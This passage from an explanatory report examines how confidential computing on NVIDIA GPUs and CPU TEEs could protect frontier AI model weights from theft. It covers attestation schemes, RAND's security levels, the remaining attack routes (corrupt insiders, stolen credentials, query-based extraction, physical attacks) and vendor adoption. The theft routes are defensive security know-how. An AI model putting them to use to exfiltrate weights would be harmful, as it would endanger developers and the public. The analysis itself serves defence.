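When the researchers announced the attack, The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it outside the laboratory. The researchers said software countermeasures were possible but likely to be expensive. Their main advice was that users must be able to trust whoever physically controls the machine. A customer could also list the specific CPUs it knows to be in secure locations and refuse to send secrets to any others.

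### Proof of Cloud

An ordinary attestation report identifies the hardware and software but not the building they are in. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares two versions of what it calls "Proof of Cloud", cryptographic evidence that a confidential workload is running on hardware belonging to a known data-centre operator.

In Intel's version, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, the cloud provider records the identity of each server it installs and signs a statement that the server is part of its inventory. The processor includes the same identity in its attestation reports. A verifier accepts a report only if the identity in it matches one the provider has signed. The scheme is fairly simple, but it does not check the hypervisor or other host software.

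Data Center Execution Assurance, developed at the blockchain research company Flashbots, also checks the hypervisor. It combines the processor's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that the provider vouches for. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who work with Flashbots, acknowledge it takes more effort to integrate. They think Intel's simpler version may be enough when one company owns and manages the servers, or when contracts bind the companies involved.

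Google already signs certificates for the virtual security chips in its cloud, and Flashbots has added a check for Google Cloud's involvement to its attestation software. But as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe them, both schemes establish where the CPU is, not the GPU. They would make it harder to pass off a machine elsewhere as one in an approved data centre, but the genuine virtual machine would still have to confirm which GPU it was using.

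Proof of Cloud also leaves the customer relying on the provider. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), the paper that introduced the Flashbots scheme, justifies this by arguing that a provider caught tampering with its own servers would damage its reputation. That is a reasonable assumption about a large cloud company, but a weaker one about a single employee with access to the racks. Even if the provider is honest, an approved server that someone removes from the data centre can continue to produce valid evidence until the provider updates its records or the signed statement expires.

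## How far could it protect the weights of frontier models?

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, attract stronger attackers than most software does. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about 30 experts and lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the data centre, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets.

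### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

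Confidential computing first appears at SL4, with the qualification "when available", and SL5 includes everything in SL4. It is one of many measures at SL4, which also includes isolated storage for the weights, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests for employees, and four independent layers of security. SL5 raises the number of layers to eight and adds a storage network with no outside connections, as well as supervision for everyone who enters. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

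The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though they disagreed about much of SL4 and SL5. In mid-2024, RAND thought it feasible in the near term but not ready for production, although NVIDIA had released the H100's confidential computing mode for general use that spring.

RAND also attaches conditions, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise in their white paper. The TEE must include protections against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside the TEE. The code running there must be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

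The H100's confidential computing mode, as NVIDIA documents it, falls short even of what RAND means by confidential computing at SL4. The documentation puts physical attacks out of scope, the key-release procedure leaves the key with a broker outside the TEE, and a developer can't audit the closed-source parts of CUDA. The key problem is the easiest to fix, because a developer could run the key service inside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this takes difficult engineering, since some TEEs have no permanent storage and a key service in one would have to stay running to keep its keys.

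### What a developer has to build around the chip

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into systemic and introduced ones. Systemic risks come with the components and include flaws in the CPU's or GPU's isolation, parts tampered with before delivery, and ciphers that mathematicians learn to break. A developer can do little about these except install patches quickly and, at SL5, employ people to look for unknown flaws. Introduced risks come from the developer's design and settings, such as a policy that releases the key to the wrong machine. Audits and simulated attacks can catch many of these introduced risks.

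Much of the white paper's design advice is about keeping the software inside the TEE small and open to inspection. That software should load the weights, run the model and do nothing else. It should contain no secrets, because the program is not encrypted and anyone who obtains a copy can reverse-engineer it. Everyone involved should be able to read the source code and, ideally, rebuild exactly the same program from it. Without that rebuild check, an intruder on the build server could add code that leaks the weights, and an audit of the source code would not find it.

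Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for the riskiest models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. The developer must also stop old versions of the serving software from getting the key. Otherwise, an attacker can start a version with a known flaw, let it collect the key, and then break into it.

The white paper describes two ways to get weights to an accelerator, meaning a GPU or similar chip. In one, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along encrypted data it cannot read. In the other, which NVIDIA uses for the H100, a TEE on the CPU handles the decrypted weights first, so a forged CPU report endangers them. OpenAI's 2024 call for trusted computing on AI accelerators was closer to the first. OpenAI wanted weights to stay encrypted until they were loaded onto the GPU, with the option of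 encrypting them for particular GPUs. With a chip that did this, weaknesses in the CPU would no longer expose the weights.

### Which thefts would it stop?

RAND did not score confidential computing against its nine categories of theft. Judging by the evidence on the H100, confidential computing partly protects against eight of them and does not protect against the ninth, AI-specific attacks.

| Route to the weights | Where confidential mode helps | Where it doesn't |
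|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws in the host's software | Flaws in software inside the virtual machine |
| Stolen or guessed credentials | Host administrators' logins | Logins that control the key broker |
| Breaking the access controls | Key requests from unapproved software | Forged attestation reports |
| Going around the main defences | Some wrong settings, such as a GPU in developer mode | Unencrypted copies of the weights elsewhere |
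| AI-specific attacks | Nowhere | Copying through outputs; flaws in machine-learning software |
| Eavesdropping and side channels | Taps on PCIe | Side channels; taps on Hopper's NVLink |
| Physical access | Pulling the GPU out of its slot | Attacks on the CPU's memory; opening the GPU package |
| Supply chain | Counterfeit GPUs and altered firmware | Malicious parts or firmware from the vendor itself |
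| Bribery, extortion and planted staff | Data-centre staff | Staff who can approve software or release keys |

The mode protects weights best against a malicious host administrator working through software. If the CPU has its security updates and nobody tampers with the hardware, the administrator finds only encrypted weights on the disk and in the host's memory. They can still keep a copy of the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to fail. That may take years, and by then the model will probably be out of date, though any dangerous knowledge in it may still be current.

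An insider at the developer is a much bigger problem if they can approve the software that runs inside the TEE. Attestation proves only that the running software was approved, not that the approval was honest. A corrupt employee could approve a program that copies the weights out, and the hardware would then shield that program from inspection by the host. RAND's SL3 includes a requirement that more than one person authorise sensitive actions, which would help. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

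Stolen credentials can have the same effect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps its encrypted weights and its key service in one cloud account. An attacker who takes over the administrator's login can find the weights, edit the key service's policy to grant themselves access, and decrypt the weights without attacking the hardware. The developer could run the key service on its own machine, but it would then have to build a secure machine.

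Flaws in the approved software are hard to rule out, because a model server has to process requests from strangers. If one request exploits a bug, the attacker's code runs inside the TEE, next to the decrypted weights. RAND's limit on the output rate would then help more than encryption. Copying out 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, but less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits incredibly useful and inexpensive, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

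Some attackers send the model many questions and use the answers to reconstruct some of its parameters or to train an imitation. The TEE doesn't prevent this, because they use the model in the ordinary way and never need direct access to the weights. RAND's defences are separate measures, such as monitoring for malicious queries and limiting how many each account can send. Confidential mode could make the monitoring harder. If a service hides prompts from the model's developer, as Cohere says its Model Vault does, the developer can't check them for signs of copying except through approved software inside the TEE.

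A state with physical access is the hardest attacker to stop. It could easily carry out an attack like TEE.fail, and it could afford to ruin many GPUs while learning to open one. Long-term covert access would be more useful to it than a raid, since a server that has lost power should hold only encrypted weights. A state might also pressure a vendor. Anyone able to sign firmware as NVIDIA could, in principle, produce a version that opens the firewall and still passes attestation. RAND cautions that its security levels mostly assume a foreign state acting in secret, and that it will be significantly harder for companies to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

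### Fitting a frontier model into protected memory

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the largest models of 2025 had up to a few trillion parameters. A trillion weights stored at one byte each need about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and in ordinary confidential mode each virtual machine can use only one GPU. Even eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes in total, could not hold those weights. At half a byte each, the weights would need 500 gigabytes and fit on the eight GPUs, leaving 140 gigabytes for everything else the GPUs have to store.

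Using eight GPUs together requires Protected PCIe, which became generally available with NVIDIA's CUDA 12.8. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), it gives one confidential virtual machine all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. NVLink traffic is unencrypted in this mode, so its protection comes from giving the whole group to one virtual machine, which keeps other customers off the connections.

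Someone who tapped NVLink could therefore read the traffic. During normal serving, that would probably reveal more about users' requests than about the weights, because each GPU usually keeps its own share of the weights and sends the others intermediate results. During training, GPUs can send each other the weights themselves. In August 2025, Protected PCIe still could not replace encryption keys, so an application would crash if its encryption counters ran out.

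Two servers with eight H100s each would have enough memory for the trillion-weight model, but confidential mode does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without going through the CPU. Using eight H200s, which are also Hopper GPUs, would be simpler. NVIDIA supports Protected PCIe on the H200, and eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, just enough for the weights and a little working data.

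Blackwell removed much of the difficulty, but not immediately. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. By July 2026, it described support for up to eight B200s or B300s, with encryption on NVLink. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, so eight have 2,304 gigabytes, enough for a trillion weights even at two bytes each.

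Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protected area to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including NVLink. The CPUs are NVIDIA's own Vera chips, so an attacker could not simply reuse the TEE.fail results from Intel and AMD processors. But the independent security tests described earlier did not cover Vera Rubin either, so for now the only evidence that its protection works is NVIDIA's own claims.

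### Who is using it

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which is aimed at frontier developers. Sina's news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way to run sensitive models on dedicated servers that belong to someone else. "Bare metal" means the developer rents the whole machine and manages all its software, instead of renting a virtual machine from the cloud company.

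This changes whom the developer has to trust. For AI labs on dedicated hosts, NVIDIA's documentation puts the owner of the infrastructure outside the trust boundary, but it says that the tenant's own host software and administrators "remain trusted". A confidential virtual machine is meant to keep out host administrators whoever employs them, so a lab that uses this arrangement instead gets protection from the cloud company but gives up some protection from its own staff. That loss matters, given how much RAND's experts worried about insiders, and a lab would have to make up for it with strict controls on its own administrators.

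NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and two eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 processors, the HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8. Cohere plans to build Confidential Bare Metal into Model Vault, and Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 NVL72 racks. According to Sina, the cloud companies CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's confidential computing. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo are to sell certified systems.

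Cloud companies may support confidential computing without developers using it, and many of the announcements about well-known models concern users' privacy. Google's Gemini is in preview on servers that customers can keep on their own premises, where weights are hardest to protect. NVIDIA emphasises that Blackwell's confidential computing keeps customers' prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted on these servers, although IT-Online reports that it also protects sensitive code in the models and helps model owners. In the same post, NVIDIA describes OpenAI's use of GB200 and GB300 racks at Google Cloud, including for ChatGPT, only as large-scale inference. Those racks may support confidential mode, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has switched it on.

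The clearest examples of weight protection come from NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page. Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use Blackwell's confidential computing to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and the speech company Deepgram does the same for its voice models with Fortanix. These are short descriptions by a vendor of its customers, without technical detail. None of the announcements mentions a developer that keeps every copy of its most capable model under confidential computing. Tools for tracking such copies are at an early stage. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, introduced a Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence.

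Every copy of the weights needs protection because a thief needs only one. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, argues that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre where the developer runs them. A large developer may serve the same model on several generations of NVIDIA GPUs and on other companies' accelerators, some of which may have no equivalent of the H100's mode. As a workaround for such chips, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the accelerator to a TEE on the CPU and blocking all other access to it. They caution that this "is not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.
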